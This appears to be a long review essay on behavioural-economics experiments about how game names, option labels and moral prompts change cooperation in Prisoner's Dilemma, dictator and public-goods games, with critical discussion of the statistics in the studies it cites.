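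The researchers first described the rules to a mathematics class at a Swedish university and asked what real situation they resembled. Common answers were teamwork, investments, gambling and paying taxes. In the first online study, 193 people read the rules without a name for the game, stated how much they would put in, and then answered whether the game clearly reminded them of teamwork and of paying taxes. The 61 per cent who said yes to teamwork said they would put in 56 units on average, compared with 45 for the others. Being reminded of taxes, as 24 per cent were, made no difference.

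A second group of 90 read the same rules with a name given to the game. They would have put in 57 units in "The Teamwork Game" and 41 in "The Paying Taxes Game". The first figure is about what people gave when they thought of teamwork unprompted, and the second is roughly what they gave when they did not. Eriksson and Strimling think the tax name works by keeping people from thinking of teamwork.

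No money was at stake in those two studies, and the groups took part at different times. The third study randomly assigned 528 people to a named or an unnamed game and gave each a one-in-ten chance of receiving what they earned. The same pattern appeared, but it was weaker. Participants who thought of teamwork, either because of the name or on their own, put in 55 or 56 units, and the rest put in 47. The difference between the two names alone, 59 versus 50 units, fell just short of statistical significance.

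These figures suggest that some people read the neutral game as teamwork and others do not, rather than everyone sharing one default reading, so the neutral average mixes the two groups. A team story can then change the minds only of people who had not already thought of teamwork, while a market story can change the minds of all those who had. If most people think of teamwork anyway, the team story can raise cooperation only a little and the market story can lower it a lot, which is the lopsided pattern that Engel and Rand found.

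A rough calculation can start from the third study, where 76 per cent thought of teamwork in the part that asked for associations after the decision. It assumes that the same share of Engel and Rand's neutral group did, that the market story stopped everyone from thinking of teamwork, and that the team story made everyone think of it. A market effect of 16 points then implies that people who think of teamwork cooperate about 21 points more often than people who do not. The team story should add about 5 points by making the remaining 24 per cent think of teamwork, an effect the experiment could easily have missed. With the 61 per cent from the first study, the team story should have added about 10 points, which the results more or less rule out. So if the stories work in this way, a large majority must have read the neutral game as cooperative, and Engel and Rand are right about most people.

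That calculation depends heavily on uncertain figures. The share who thought of teamwork rose from 61 per cent in the first study to between 76 and 80 per cent in the third, on the same yes-or-no question. The share also comes from a four-player game, which may look more like teamwork than a two-player game.

Another problem is that cooperative people may simply be quicker to think of teamwork, in which case the association would have no effect of its own. Eriksson and Strimling tried to address this in their last two studies by changing the association. They added a sentence to the rules telling half the participants that people in such experiments commonly put in all of their money, and the other half that people commonly put in none. In the first group 79 per cent thought of teamwork, compared with 63 per cent in the second. When money was at stake, contributions were 62 and 48 units respectively.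 In the statistical analysis, the change in associations accounted for about 4 units of this 14-unit difference.

I would not put much weight on the 4 units, to use a plain judgement: the sentence mainly told people what others do.

 The news may have raised contributions directly and brought teamwork to mind as a by-product.

Beliefs and associations are hard to separate in these data. In the first two studies, people who expected the same contribution from others gave about the same amount whether or not they had teamwork in mind. This fits the belief account of the Stockholm experiments. Eriksson and Strimling are less sure about the Stockholm group's main evidence for that account, which is that the game's name stopped mattering when one player moved first. They suggest that a game played in turns may look less like a joint effort, so the word "community" may no longer have matched what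 people saw. They call this speculation, and the Stockholm group did not ask the students what either version reminded them of.

Eriksson and Strimling describe a Japanese study by Yamagishi and colleagues (2013), in which participants played several two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then rated how closely each resembled various real situations. In all the games, people who saw the game as similar to a collaboration cooperated more, and differences in how much they generally valued other people's earnings did not explain this. Seeing the game as similar to a business transaction did not predict cooperation. However, participants rated the games after making their choices, so cooperating may have led them to see a game as a collaboration.

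All of these studies offered participants a short list of situations, which may have suggested answers to them. In *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, Detemple (2024) let 600 Prolific participants describe in their own words what the games brought to mind. They played a dictator game and a trust game, in which one person can send points to another, the experimenter doubles them, and the receiver decides how many to return. Assistants then sorted the answers into categories such as charity, gambling and dealings with friends. The chance that two randomly chosen participants gave answers in different categories was 84 per cent for the dictator game and up to 88 per cent for the trust game. Almost 30 per cent of senders in the trust game thought of something that involved no other person, such as a lottery or the stock market.

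Neither game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so these figures do not show how many people would think of teamwork in one. But they make it doubtful that participants all think of the same situation by default. Detemple also called the games a "community decision situation" for half of the sample, and this did not systematically change what people thought of. If names work by bringing a particular situation to mind, this one was too weak to do so.

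### Neutral wording as a choice

The preference for bare instructions goes back to the founders of experimental economics. In *Experimental methods*, a 2026 review of the field's rules, Gneezy quotes Vernon Smith's 1976 warning against calling an abstract commodity "wheat". Participants might then bring their own feelings about wheat to a market where the experimenter wants to set the values. Others add that economic theories leave out context, so a fair test should too. They also argue that loaded words add noise or push people towards the answer the experimenter seems to want.

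Context changes behaviour in some experiments but not in others. Gneezy describes a bribery experiment in which people offered fewer bribes when the instructions used the word, and another in which rich and abstract instructions produced similar results. In one experiment on pollution, environmental language made people pollute less. In another, people in the role of power-plant managers under-reported their emissions more often than people who traded neutral "coupons". Context can also help people understand a task. About 20 per cent of participants solve a logic puzzle about cards, but about 60 per cent solve the same puzzle when it is about the drinking age in a bar.

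Engel and Rand's objection also applies to comparisons between payoff tables. If participants supply their own story, a researcher who changes the payoffs in a neutral game may also change the story. With the standard table, each player gets two and a half times as much when both cooperate as when both defect, so it is natural to think of teamwork. That is much less natural with the other table, where each gets 20 cents if both cooperate and 16 if both defect. Some of the 21-point fall under neutral wording may come from this change in what the game resembles, and the experiment cannot separate it from the direct effect of the money.

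### Words against payoffs

In Engel and Rand's experiment, changing the payoffs affected cooperation more than any change of wording did. Cooperation fell by 21 points between the two payoff tables under neutral wording and by 26 points on average across the four descriptions, while the market description lowered it by 15 to 17 points.

Gächter and colleagues provide more evidence on payoffs, from 1,993 participants in three experiments. They measured the gain from mutual cooperation as the difference between what each player gets when both cooperate and when both defect, divided by what each gets when both cooperate. This gain is 0.6 (12/20) and 0.2 (4/20) in Engel and Rand's tables, and Gächter and colleagues also used these two levels. Their eight tables also varied the temptation to defect on a cooperator and the risk of cooperating with a defector, so that each of the three quantities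 could change while the other two stayed fixed.

In their single-game experiment on MTurk, the two payoff tables in each of four pairs differed only in the gain from mutual cooperation. Raising that gain from 0.2 to 0.6 increased cooperation by 14 points in two pairs, 3 in another and 0 in the last, an average of 8 points. Neither temptation nor risk had a reliable effect. The market story therefore lowered cooperation by about twice as much as the higher gain raised it on average, and by about as much as the gap between the most and least cooperative of the eight tables (64 and 47 per cent).

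Engel and Rand's second table changed the temptation to defect along with the gain from cooperating, which is one possible reason the payoffs mattered so much more to their participants. Gächter and colleagues found that temptation mattered when the same people played all eight games in a row, and their estimates imply a fall in cooperation between Engel and Rand's two tables of about 14 points for MTurk workers and 16 for students. But the people in that experiment probably responded to temptation because they noticed it changing. Engel and Rand's participants saw only one table each, so this explanation does not fit them well. Inattention is another possible reason, since people who click at random respond to neither payoffs nor words. Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) estimated in *The Experimenters’ Dilemma* that 60 per cent of observations on MTurk and 19 per cent on Prolific were noisy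 behaviour.

The effects of wording and payoffs can't be compared on a common scale, because an experimenter can always change the payoffs more. When Charness and colleagues doubled the reward for mutual cooperation, cooperation rose by 37 points, more than with any story on MTurk. But one market story had about as much effect as a moderate change in payoffs.

Gächter and colleagues used minimal wording, calling the options "A" and "B" and randomly varying which letter stood for cooperation. They also asked each participant how likely the partner was to choose A. In the single-game experiment, most people expected the partner to choose A, whether it stood for cooperation or defection and whatever the payoffs were. The form of the question may have encouraged that answer, and correct guesses earned nothing. Still, the letter predicted people's stated beliefs far better than the payoffs did.

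## A larger test of the game's name

Neither the Stockholm group nor Engel and Rand reported what players expected of each other. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020) measured those expectations in *Playing a different game*, which reports two studies with a total of 1,615 participants. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma described as either a "community" game or a "stock exchange" game. They also estimated how others would behave and said how much they thought the two players' interests conflicted.

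In the first study, players chose between two options, and the community name raised cooperation. In the second, they chose how much to cooperate, and the name had no detectable effect. Columbus and colleagues concluded that label effects may not generalise well.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reviews earlier experiments and puts the gap at 10.7 percentage points in favour of the community name, presumably in the two-option game. That is a little over half the 18.5 points in Stockholm. The review also gives the number of participants as 204, which is hard to believe, because a gap of 10.7 points passes the usual test of significance only if the two groups together have about 340 people or more, and Columbus and colleagues report that the effect replicated. The review gives the same figure for Engel and Rand, so it may be a copying error. If 204 is correct,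 the 10.7 points could easily be chance.

### When interests seem to conflict

*Subjective Interdependence and Prosocial Behaviour* (Columbus and Molho, 2021) defines conflict of interests as the degree to which one person's gain is another's loss. Researchers measure how much conflict people perceive by asking whether they agree with statements such as "We can both obtain our preferred outcomes". The answers match the real payoffs to some extent. Across several studies, people's perceptions of how their outcomes depended on each other explained about 25 to 50 per cent of the variation in behaviour between different economic games. But inexperienced negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict. They correct this by asking questions or seeing how things turn out, which players in a one-shot game cannot do.

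One simple measure of the real conflict is the correlation between the two players' earnings across the four outcomes. It is −1 if whatever one player gains the other loses, and +1 if they always gain and lose together. If cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, the correlation is −2*bc* / (*b*² + *c*²). In the standard table, where *b* is 20 cents and *c* is 8, it is −0.69. In Engel and Rand's second table, where *c* is 16 cents, it is −0.98, so the players' interests are almost completely opposed.

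Columbus and colleagues propose that a game's name changes how much conflict a player sees in it. In their formal model, seeing more or less conflict can change her choice even if her belief about the other player and her concern for that player stay the same.

The player in the guilt calculation has a guilt *k* of 16 cents. She cooperates only if her belief reaches *c* / *k*, which is one half when *c* is 8 cents, so at a belief of 40 per cent she defects. If the community name makes the players' interests look closer, she might treat the 8 cents she would gain by defecting as only 5. The correlation she perceives would then rise from −0.69 to −0.47, and her threshold would fall to 5/16, or about 31 per cent. She would now cooperate, although her belief and guilt have not changed.

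Someone who has just read that defecting pays 8 cents more could still treat the difference as 5 cents. She may not do the arithmetic, and may instead judge whether this is the kind of situation where people are on opposite sides. Columbus and Molho also count emotional and symbolic outcomes as part of what each person gets, so she may be weighing more than the cents in the table.

Researchers can't tell from her choice alone which of the three quantities the name changed. A cost of 5 cents with guilt of 16 gives the same threshold as a cost of 8 cents with guilt of 25.6, and a player who became more optimistic would also cooperate. A sceptic could therefore call perceived conflict a preference under another name. Researchers can distinguish the two only by measuring them separately, for example by asking players about the situation and also watching how they divide money in other tasks.

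### What the mediation analysis can show

Columbus and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Suppose the community name lowers perceived conflict by half a point on a seven-point scale. Suppose also that, among people who saw the same name, each extra point of perceived conflict goes with 14 percentage points less cooperation. The part that runs through perceived conflict is then 0.5 × 14, or 7 percentage points. If the name raises cooperation by 10.7 points in total, the other 3.7 come from something else.

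Perceived conflict was a mediator in their data. Beliefs about others' behaviour and social preferences were not.

The first step of such an analysis is sound because players are randomly assigned a name for the game, so a difference in perceived conflict between the two groups must come from the name. The second step is weaker because perceptions were not randomly assigned, and people who see little conflict may differ in other ways from people who see a lot. For example, a trusting person may both see less conflict and cooperate more. Someone who has decided to defect may also describe the players' interests as opposed to make the decision look reasonable.

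The failure of beliefs to mediate is not conclusive either. If players report their beliefs carelessly, or never formed precise ones, their reports will be a poor guide to what they expected. An analysis that measures perceived conflict well and beliefs poorly will attribute the effect to perceived conflict whenever the two are correlated. They probably are, since Ockenfels and Schier (2020) argue in *Games as frames* that games in which interests conflict make people more pessimistic about others in whatever they play next than games in which interests agree.

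Columbus and colleagues therefore also varied perceived conflict independently of the game's name. People led to see more conflict were equally common under both names, so the name can't explain any difference in cooperation between them and other participants. Perceived conflict did affect cooperation. This is better evidence than the mediation analysis, which can't rule out that trusting people both see less conflict and cooperate more, or that defectors report more conflict to excuse their choice.

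Telling people, or hinting to them, that their interests conflict also gives them a reason to expect defection, so the manipulation may have worked partly by changing their expectations. It doesn't establish how much of the name's effect is due to perceived conflict, since a name might shift perceptions much less than a manipulation built for the purpose. The analysis was exploratory, so someone should repeat it as a planned test. Columbus and Molho describe the effect of these perceptions on behaviour as "at least partly causal", which seems about right.

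### Can both accounts be true?

*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) reports the Stockholm experiments. Its main evidence that names work through beliefs is that the name stopped mattering in sequential play. If names worked by changing how competitive the situation seems, they should still affect a second mover, who already knows what the partner did.

The name should affect fewer second movers than simultaneous players, though. A second mover who has seen cooperation cooperates if her guilt is at least *c*. If the name lowers *c* from 8 cents to 5, it changes the choices only of second movers whose guilt is between 5 and 8 cents. In the simultaneous game, if players believe there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will cooperate, it changes the choices of those whose guilt is between 12.5 and 20 cents. If guilt were spread evenly between 5 and 20 cents,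 the name would have 40 per cent as much effect on second movers as on simultaneous players. The gap of 14 points at the School of Economics would shrink to about 6, which the small sequential experiment had little chance of finding. The sequential result is therefore only weak evidence against perceived conflict.

The experiments in which a computer chose for the partner are harder to explain this way. The person who received the computer's earnings still had interests that conflicted with the student's, so a name that made the conflict look smaller should have raised cooperation. The increase was only 1.9 points. Perhaps students stop thinking about whether interests are shared or opposed when no partner is choosing, but that is an extra assumption.

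Dictator games fit better. In the plain version, every dollar the recipient gets is a dollar the dictator loses, so the correlation between their earnings is −1, which the title can hardly hide. The belief account also predicts no effect here, though. Capraro and colleagues found that the dictator game and the Prisoner's Dilemma share a motive but not all motives. Their MTurk workers played a dictator game after the Prisoner's Dilemma, and almost everyone who gave in it had cooperated earlier, while some cooperators gave nothing. A name has the most room to affect whatever moved those cooperators, such as hope that the partner would cooperate or the chance to increase total earnings.

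### Why a choice of amounts might hide the effect

An effect should be easier to detect when people choose an amount instead of one of two options, because an amount gives the researcher more information about each person. Capraro and colleagues let workers send any part of 10 cents, and the spread of choices (the standard deviation) was about 40 per cent of the sum. In a two-option game with cooperation near one half, it is about 50 per cent. If the name raised average transfers by the same 10.7 percentage points, a researcher would need about 220 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, compared with about 340 in a two-option game.

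So the name probably has a smaller effect on amounts, if it has one. The workers' choices suggest a reason. Only 6.2 per cent sent anything other than nothing, half or everything, and the fifth who sent half seem to be hard to move, since even a higher multiplier did not change their share. When they explained themselves, 22 per cent said that they were unsure whether the partner would cooperate, and 16 per cent described half as a compromise between generosity and self-interest. (Only about 59 people sent half, so the second figure is nine or ten of them.)

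A two-option game makes undecided people take a side, and they are likely to follow a hint in the game's name. When they can choose how much to send, they can send half under either name.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly undecided people follow the hint in the name, which nobody has measured. Suppose that, in a two-option game, the community name raises cooperation by 30 points among the fifth of people who would rather send half. That group then contributes 5.8 points to the overall gap, and everyone else contributes the remaining 4.9. When people can choose an amount, the first group sends half whatever the game is called, so the gap shrinks to 4.9 points. Detecting that gap would take about 1,050 people per group, more than Columbus's two studies had together. On these assumptions, the second study would probably have missed a real effect.

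But framing can still matter when players choose an amount, as they did in an experiment by Goerg and colleagues. Describing that game as giving or taking changed what players did and what they expected. A game's name may have a weaker effect than that kind of change. Choosing an amount may also make players think about degrees of generosity, and a middle option may make the game look less like a contest, whatever its name.

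The true effect may also be the same in both studies. A significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the effects differ, since observed gaps of 10 and 5 points can both come from the same true value. A clean test would randomly assign people in one experiment both to a name for the game and to either two options or many to choose from.

### The same names in group games

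Group contribution games also let people choose amounts, and the same names have mostly had little effect in them. The review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs* concludes that labels have weaker effects in groups than between two players. The number of players may explain this difference, but the choice of amounts could explain it equally well, because nearly all the two-player experiments in the review offered only two options. Columbus's second study, which had two players and a choice of amounts, suggests that the choice of amounts is the reason.

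The review's own experiment took place in a Zurich laboratory in December 2013, with 188 people. Each session was titled "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" or just "Game". The title appeared on the front page and in every heading, and participants had to enter it on the computer before they started, so it was hard to miss. Participants played in groups of four and had 20 points each. The experimenters multiplied the group's contributions to a common pot by 1.6 and shared the total equally, so each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor.

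Participants made one decision, then played ten rounds, and the computer put them into a new group for each. The table gives average contributions in points.

| Title | Single decision | Expected from others | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 10.5 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| Community Game | 11.2 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| Wall Street Game | 11.5 | 11.0 | 7.4 |
| Environment Game | 11.9 | 10.8 | 9.6 |

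In the single decision, Wall Street participants contributed slightly more than Community participants. With 48 people under each name, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.7 points, or 13 per cent of what each person had, so the Community name could still modestly increase contributions. Expectations did not differ either.

Participants also stated what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, so they didn't have to guess what the others would do. Wall Street participants stated higher contributions than Community participants (p = 0.041), the opposite of what should happen if the community name made people see less conflict. This is one of several comparisons and could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the name makes people more willing to cooperate when their belief about others' contributions is fixed.

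Over the ten rounds, contributions started at similar levels under both names, then fell by more than half under the Wall Street name, from 10.5 to 4.6 points. Under the community name, participants who had shown concern for others in a separate set of decisions about dividing money kept giving, from 76 per cent of their points in the first round to 67 per cent in the last. Contributions from the same kind of participant fell from 49 to 29 per cent under the Wall Street name. The researchers suggest that the community name encourages people who already care about others to act on that concern.

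This result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. That value must come from a test that treats the 48 players as independent, but players in a session kept meeting each other and responding to what they saw. A group that happened to contribute little early on could therefore lower contributions for the whole session, and there were only two sessions for each name, so chance could produce the gap more easily than the p-value implies. We can also learn little from these ten rounds, as from Liberman's seven, about strangers who meet once.

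One Zurich result is relevant to the single decision. Beliefs and concern for others together explained at least 71 per cent of the variation in contributions under the other three titles, but only 38 per cent under the Wall Street name. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured factor affected contributions under that name, such as misperception of the game or guesses about what others expected. Perceived conflict is another possible factor. Some people may treat "Wall Street" as a contest in which their usual concern for others does not apply, while other people ignore the title.

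Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), in *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, studied a game in which one player contributes before the rest of the group. They called the game either Wall Street or Community, and the players either "First Mover" and "Second Movers" or "Leader" and "Followers". Across two studies, contributions were significantly lower under the Community name, but only when the player who went first was called a First Mover. That player contributed less, and the others followed.

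If "community" had a fixed meaning that makes people cooperative, it should have raised cooperation with either player title. Perhaps "First Mover" sounds like a business or strategy term and clashes with "community", or perhaps "Leader" reminds people of a duty to set an example that the community name alone does not supply. Either way, results from one pair of words may not apply to other pairs.

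The published article also reverses a conclusion of the 2020 working paper, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, in which the difference between the names disappeared once the analysis accounted for beliefs. In the 2024 version, players' contributions still depended strongly on what they expected of others and what they thought others expected of them, but the framing effects remained after Cartwright and Drouvelis controlled for both. This weakens one of the results supporting the belief account but does not refute the account, because stated beliefs are only a rough measure of real ones.

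## Naming the choices and appealing to morality

A name like "Community Game" describes the whole situation, and players have to work out what it implies about each choice. Experimenters can be more direct by labelling the options "I cooperate" and "I cheat", or by asking players which option is morally right just before they choose. *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (2020) reviews both kinds of experiment together. Relabelling the options changes the frame, while asking a question beforehand is a prompt, which gives players something extra to think about without changing the wording of the options or payoffs.

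### A question before the choice

Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues tested moral prompts on MTurk in *What's the right thing to do?* (2017), later published as *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2019). For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they recruited 300 people living in the United States and gave each 10 cents to keep or transfer to the other player. The experimenters doubled any transfer, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2. Two cooperators earned 20 cents each and two defectors earned 10 cents each. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator earned nothing and the defector earned 30 cents.

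Everyone first answered four questions about the payoffs, and the survey ended for anyone who got one wrong. A third of the participants then went straight to the choice. Another third first read the question "What do you personally think is the morally right thing to do in this ..." The rest read "What do you think your society considers to be the morally right thing to ..." Both of these groups answered by picking "transfer the 10c" or "don't transfer the 10c", and then made their real choice between the same two options.

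The analysis covers 257 people. Their numbers and cooperation rates follow from the regressions in the paper's supplement.

| Question before the choice | Participants | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 33% |
| What you personally think is right | 88 | 44% |
| What your society considers right | 87 | 52% |

Capraro and colleagues combined the two groups that had answered a question, since the difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.327). The combined cooperation rate was 48 per cent, 15 points higher than in the group with no question (p = 0.023). The margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Only the society question had a significant effect on its own.

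The comprehension check came before the moral question, so the three groups stayed comparable. The low cooperation rate in the group asked no question is more worrying, because it is well below the rate of about one half that Capraro's research group usually saw on MTurk. If those 82 participants happened to be unusually selfish, the measured effect is too large.

Another of their studies repeated the test with half of its 600 participants, who started with the same Prisoner's Dilemma and either one of the two questions or none. The personal question raised cooperation by 7.5 points and the society question by 14.6. Both increases are smaller than before, and neither is significant at the 5 per cent level. The average increase over both studies and both questions is 13 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points after allowing for the fact that both questions in each study were compared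 with the same neutral group. The prompt very probably raises cooperation, by roughly as much as Engel and Rand's market story lowered it.

### How long the effect lasts

A prompt would be of little use if it wore off after one choice or made people feel entitled to be selfish next time. Psychologists have found such rebounds. In one experiment that Capraro and colleagues mention, people who had bought environmentally friendly products were more likely to cheat and steal afterwards than people who had bought ordinary ones.

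Capraro and colleagues first looked for a rebound in dictator games with 200 people. In the first game, some participants answered the personal question before dividing 20 cents. In the second, everyone divided 40 cents with a new recipient and nobody saw a question. People who had answered the question gave 25.5 per cent in the second game, and the others gave 18 per cent. The larger sum was meant to stop people from repeating their first choice, though anyone thinking in percentages could still choose the same split.

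The study with 600 participants tested whether the effect carries over from one game to another. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma and a dictator game, in either order, and any question came only before the first game. Average giving in the second game was 36.8 per cent after a question and 30.9 per cent without one. None of the four separate comparisons was significant, but by combining them, Capraro and colleagues estimated that 63 per cent of the original effect carried over.

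The range around that figure runs from 5 to 122 per cent, which makes it nearly uninformative. The calculation also divides the later effect by the first effect, and some of the first effects were uncertain. For the personal question in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first effect was 7.5 points with a standard error of 7.9. When the denominator could plausibly be zero, the ratio can take almost any value. The safer reading is that nobody rebounded within the few minutes the experiment lasted.

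Pedro and Ernesto Dal Bó found a shorter-lived effect in a 2014 laboratory experiment. Participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of eight with changing partners, and partway through some of them read a reminder of the Golden Rule, treating others as one would like to be treated. Cooperation rose for a few rounds and then fell back. Players could see what others did, and cooperators disappointed by others' choices may well have stopped cooperating despite the reminder. Capraro and colleagues gave no feedback between games, so their participants could not be disappointed in this way.

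### Does the question change beliefs?

The same questions also raised giving in the dictator game, where the giver does not have to predict what the recipient will do. In the first study, 300 people could give away any part of 20 cents. They gave 21.2 per cent on average without a question and 30.6 per cent after one (p = 0.005). The names of games had no such effect when the Stockholm group tested them in the dictator game. If names work mostly by changing what players expect of each other, the moral question must also work in some other way.

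The supplement lists the effect of each question in every study, in percentage points of cooperation or of the money given.

| First game played | Personal question | Society question |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 300 people | +11.4 | +7.4 |
| Dictator game, 200 people | +5.9 | not asked |
| Dictator game, half of 600 people | +9.1 | +6.1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 300 people | +11.4 | +18.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, half of 600 people | +7.5 | +14.6 |

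The personal question had a slightly larger effect than the society question in both dictator games that used the two, while the society question had a larger effect in both Prisoner's Dilemmas. One possible reason is that thinking about what society approves of also leads people to expect their partner to cooperate, which only matters when the partner has a choice. The differences are small enough to be chance, and Capraro and colleagues did not report participants' beliefs, so this explanation is an untested guess.

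Another possible explanation for the whole effect is that some participants cooperate to avoid looking hypocritical after telling a researcher that transferring the money is right, or because the question makes it obvious what the researcher hopes to see. Capraro and colleagues also ran three donation studies, with 1,800 people in all, in which participants could give some of their 50-cent fee to one of two charities. Those who had answered a moral question gave about 44 per cent more than those who had not. In two of these studies the question was about giving money to a stranger in a game, so participants could not simply repeat their answer, though they could still guess the question's purpose.

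### Steal, give or boost

The wording of the options can have a large effect in games where only one person decides. *Playing with words*, by Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, describes an experiment by Capraro and Vanzo (2019) in which a dictator had to take a whole sum or leave all of it to the other person. Six groups read different verbs for the same two options. Dictators were most likely to leave the money when they chose between stealing and not stealing it, and least likely when they chose whether to "boost" the other person with it. Participants' moral judgements of the options explained the differences.

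The Stockholm group had also relabelled the options of a dictator game on MTurk and found no effect, so the experimenter's choice of words seems to matter a lot. "Steal" is an accusation, and it implies that the money belongs to the other person, which the payoffs do not establish.

In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales asked 332 MTurk workers in the role of recipient to pick one of the six descriptions for the dictator to read. Significantly more than a sixth, the share expected by chance, chose "steal". A follow-up study found that those who chose "steal" were more likely to expect the larger payoff than those who chose "boost". People apparently find it easier to foresee the effect of an accusation than the effect of a game's name, which the Israeli flight instructors had failed to predict.

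In *Do the right thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) asked participants to choose between an equal division of money and one with a larger total, and described one or the other as the morally right choice. People who chose whichever option was described as moral were much more cooperative in a separate Prisoner's Dilemma. Capraro and Rand conclude that cooperators mainly want to do what is right, and care less about equality or total earnings for their own sake. If so, a moral label on cooperation should have little effect on people who already see it as the right choice, and should mostly affect those who had not thought of the game in moral terms.

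### Freelancers who nearly all cooperate

Fulker and Riedl (2024), in *Cooperation in the Gig Economy*, put moral labels on the options in a Prisoner's Dilemma and saw almost no difference. In May 2022 they invited freelancers on Upwork, a platform where clients hire programmers, accountants, designers and other skilled workers, to take a seven-minute survey that paid $6. About a quarter of those invited, 122 people, completed it. The first question was a Prisoner's Dilemma against another freelancer. Mutual cooperation paid $1.50 each and mutual defection $0.50, while a lone defector earned $2 and a lone cooperator nothing. Cooperating cost $0.50 and gave the other person $1.50, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 3.

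Fulker and Riedl called the options "A" and "B", and 85 per cent cooperated. In an earlier pilot with 113 people, they had called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", and 86 per cent cooperated. They take the similar rates as a sign that moral framing played no major role.

The comparison is weak for several reasons. Fulker and Riedl did not randomly assign people to the labels, since the pilot and the main survey were separate. The game also came last in the pilot and first in the main survey, so the people who saw the moral labels had already answered questions about work and teamwork. Those questions probably raised cooperation too, unless they tired people out. And the "neutral" version always used "A" for cooperation. Gächter and colleagues found that most people expect a partner to choose A whatever it stands for, so this label could have slightly raised cooperation.

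The larger problem is that when cooperation is at 85 per cent, a label can raise it by at most 15 points. Odds give a fairer comparison of effects at different starting points. In the MTurk experiment, the moral questions raised cooperation from 33 to 48 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The same increase in odds would raise 85 per cent to only about 91. With samples of 122 and 113, the margin of error on the gap is about 9 points, so Fulker and Riedl could easily have missed an effect as strong as that of the moral questions. A label could still have lowered cooperation a long way, but "Cooperate" and "Defect" are unlikely to do that.

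It is unclear why these freelancers cooperated so much. They differ from MTurk workers, who mostly do tasks of a few minutes. The freelancers came from 66 countries, 92 per cent had a university degree, and two thirds earned more than half of their income from freelance work. Fulker and Riedl suggest that freelancers treat each other as members of one group. However, how strongly freelancers identified with the freelance community did not predict their choices. Their estimates of how many others would cooperate did predict them. Cooperators expected 68 per cent to cooperate, and defectors expected 44 per cent. Fulker and Riedl therefore think that freelancers cooperated because they expected others to do the same.

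Other features of the study may have raised cooperation. Its payoffs favoured cooperation more than the standard ones do, and it had no comprehension check to screen out confused people, who tend to cooperate more. The pay, about $60 an hour, might have made people feel generous. Even so, 85 per cent cooperation is far above the 74 per cent in Engel and Rand's most comparable neutral group, which suggests that the population sampled can matter as much as any label.

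### Any label against none

The laboratory evidence on labels for the two options is older and mixed. Zhong, Loewenstein and Murnighan (2007), in *Speaking the Same Language*, noted that researchers call the choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperative or competitive, while participants usually see only letters and numbers. They gave some participants the researchers' words for the game, the choices and the outcomes. These participants cooperated significantly more than those who saw no labels, and words such as "trust", "cooperate" and "defect" increased cooperation further.

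In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) used names for the game that included "trust game" and "cutthroat game". Most participants said they had paid no attention to the labels, yet the labels changed their choices. In a second experiment, the labels also made people expect more cooperation from others.

These results are hard to reconcile with Engel and Rand's conclusion that people already read a neutral game as cooperative. If that were true everywhere, Zhong's labels should not have increased cooperation. Perhaps players learned from the labels that the task was about dealing with another person, which a bare table of numbers may fail to convey to students in a laboratory. Differences in samples and payoffs could also explain the discrepancy. Zhong and colleagues changed several labels at once, so it is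 difficult to tell which ones raised cooperation.

Labels can also reduce cooperation. Mieth and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment by Mack and Knight in which participants cooperated less when the options were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were letters. Mack and Knight thought the words helped people understand the payoffs and so see that defecting earned more. If they were right, a clearer label could lower cooperation by improving understanding and raise it by appealing to morality, and the balance would depend on how many participants were confused to begin with. The label "competition" may also do less than "cheating" to discourage defection, because competing is fairly respectable.

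### "I cooperate" and "I cheat"

Mieth and colleagues used stronger words in a laboratory in Düsseldorf, where some participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat" and others between "A" and "B". Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 cents and mutual defection nothing. A lone defector gained 20 cents and a lone cooperator lost 10, so b/c was 2, as in the MTurk experiment. After each round, the participant could pay up to 9 cents to punish the partner, who lost 10 cents for every cent paid.

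Each participant played 20 rounds, each with a new partner shown in a photograph. A computer controlled the partners, and half of them cooperated at random. Participants learned this only at the end.

In the first experiment, with 98 participants, the labels made no significant difference to cooperation (p = 0.507). In the second, with 93 participants, partners punished anyone who defected when the partner had cooperated. People cooperated more overall, and more under the moral labels than under the letters (p < 0.001). Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales cite the study as evidence that moral words change cooperation, but the effect appeared only in the second experiment.

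Mieth and colleagues propose that a moral norm affects people's own conduct mainly when somebody enforces it. *Honesty Nudges* reports results that fit this idea from a ten-round online game. Reminders of the right thing to do made people more honest, and worked better when people were also told that an individual's dishonesty could be assessed. However, Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke (2024), in *No influence of simple moral awareness cues on cheating behaviour*, found that moral cues had no effect among 551 online participants.

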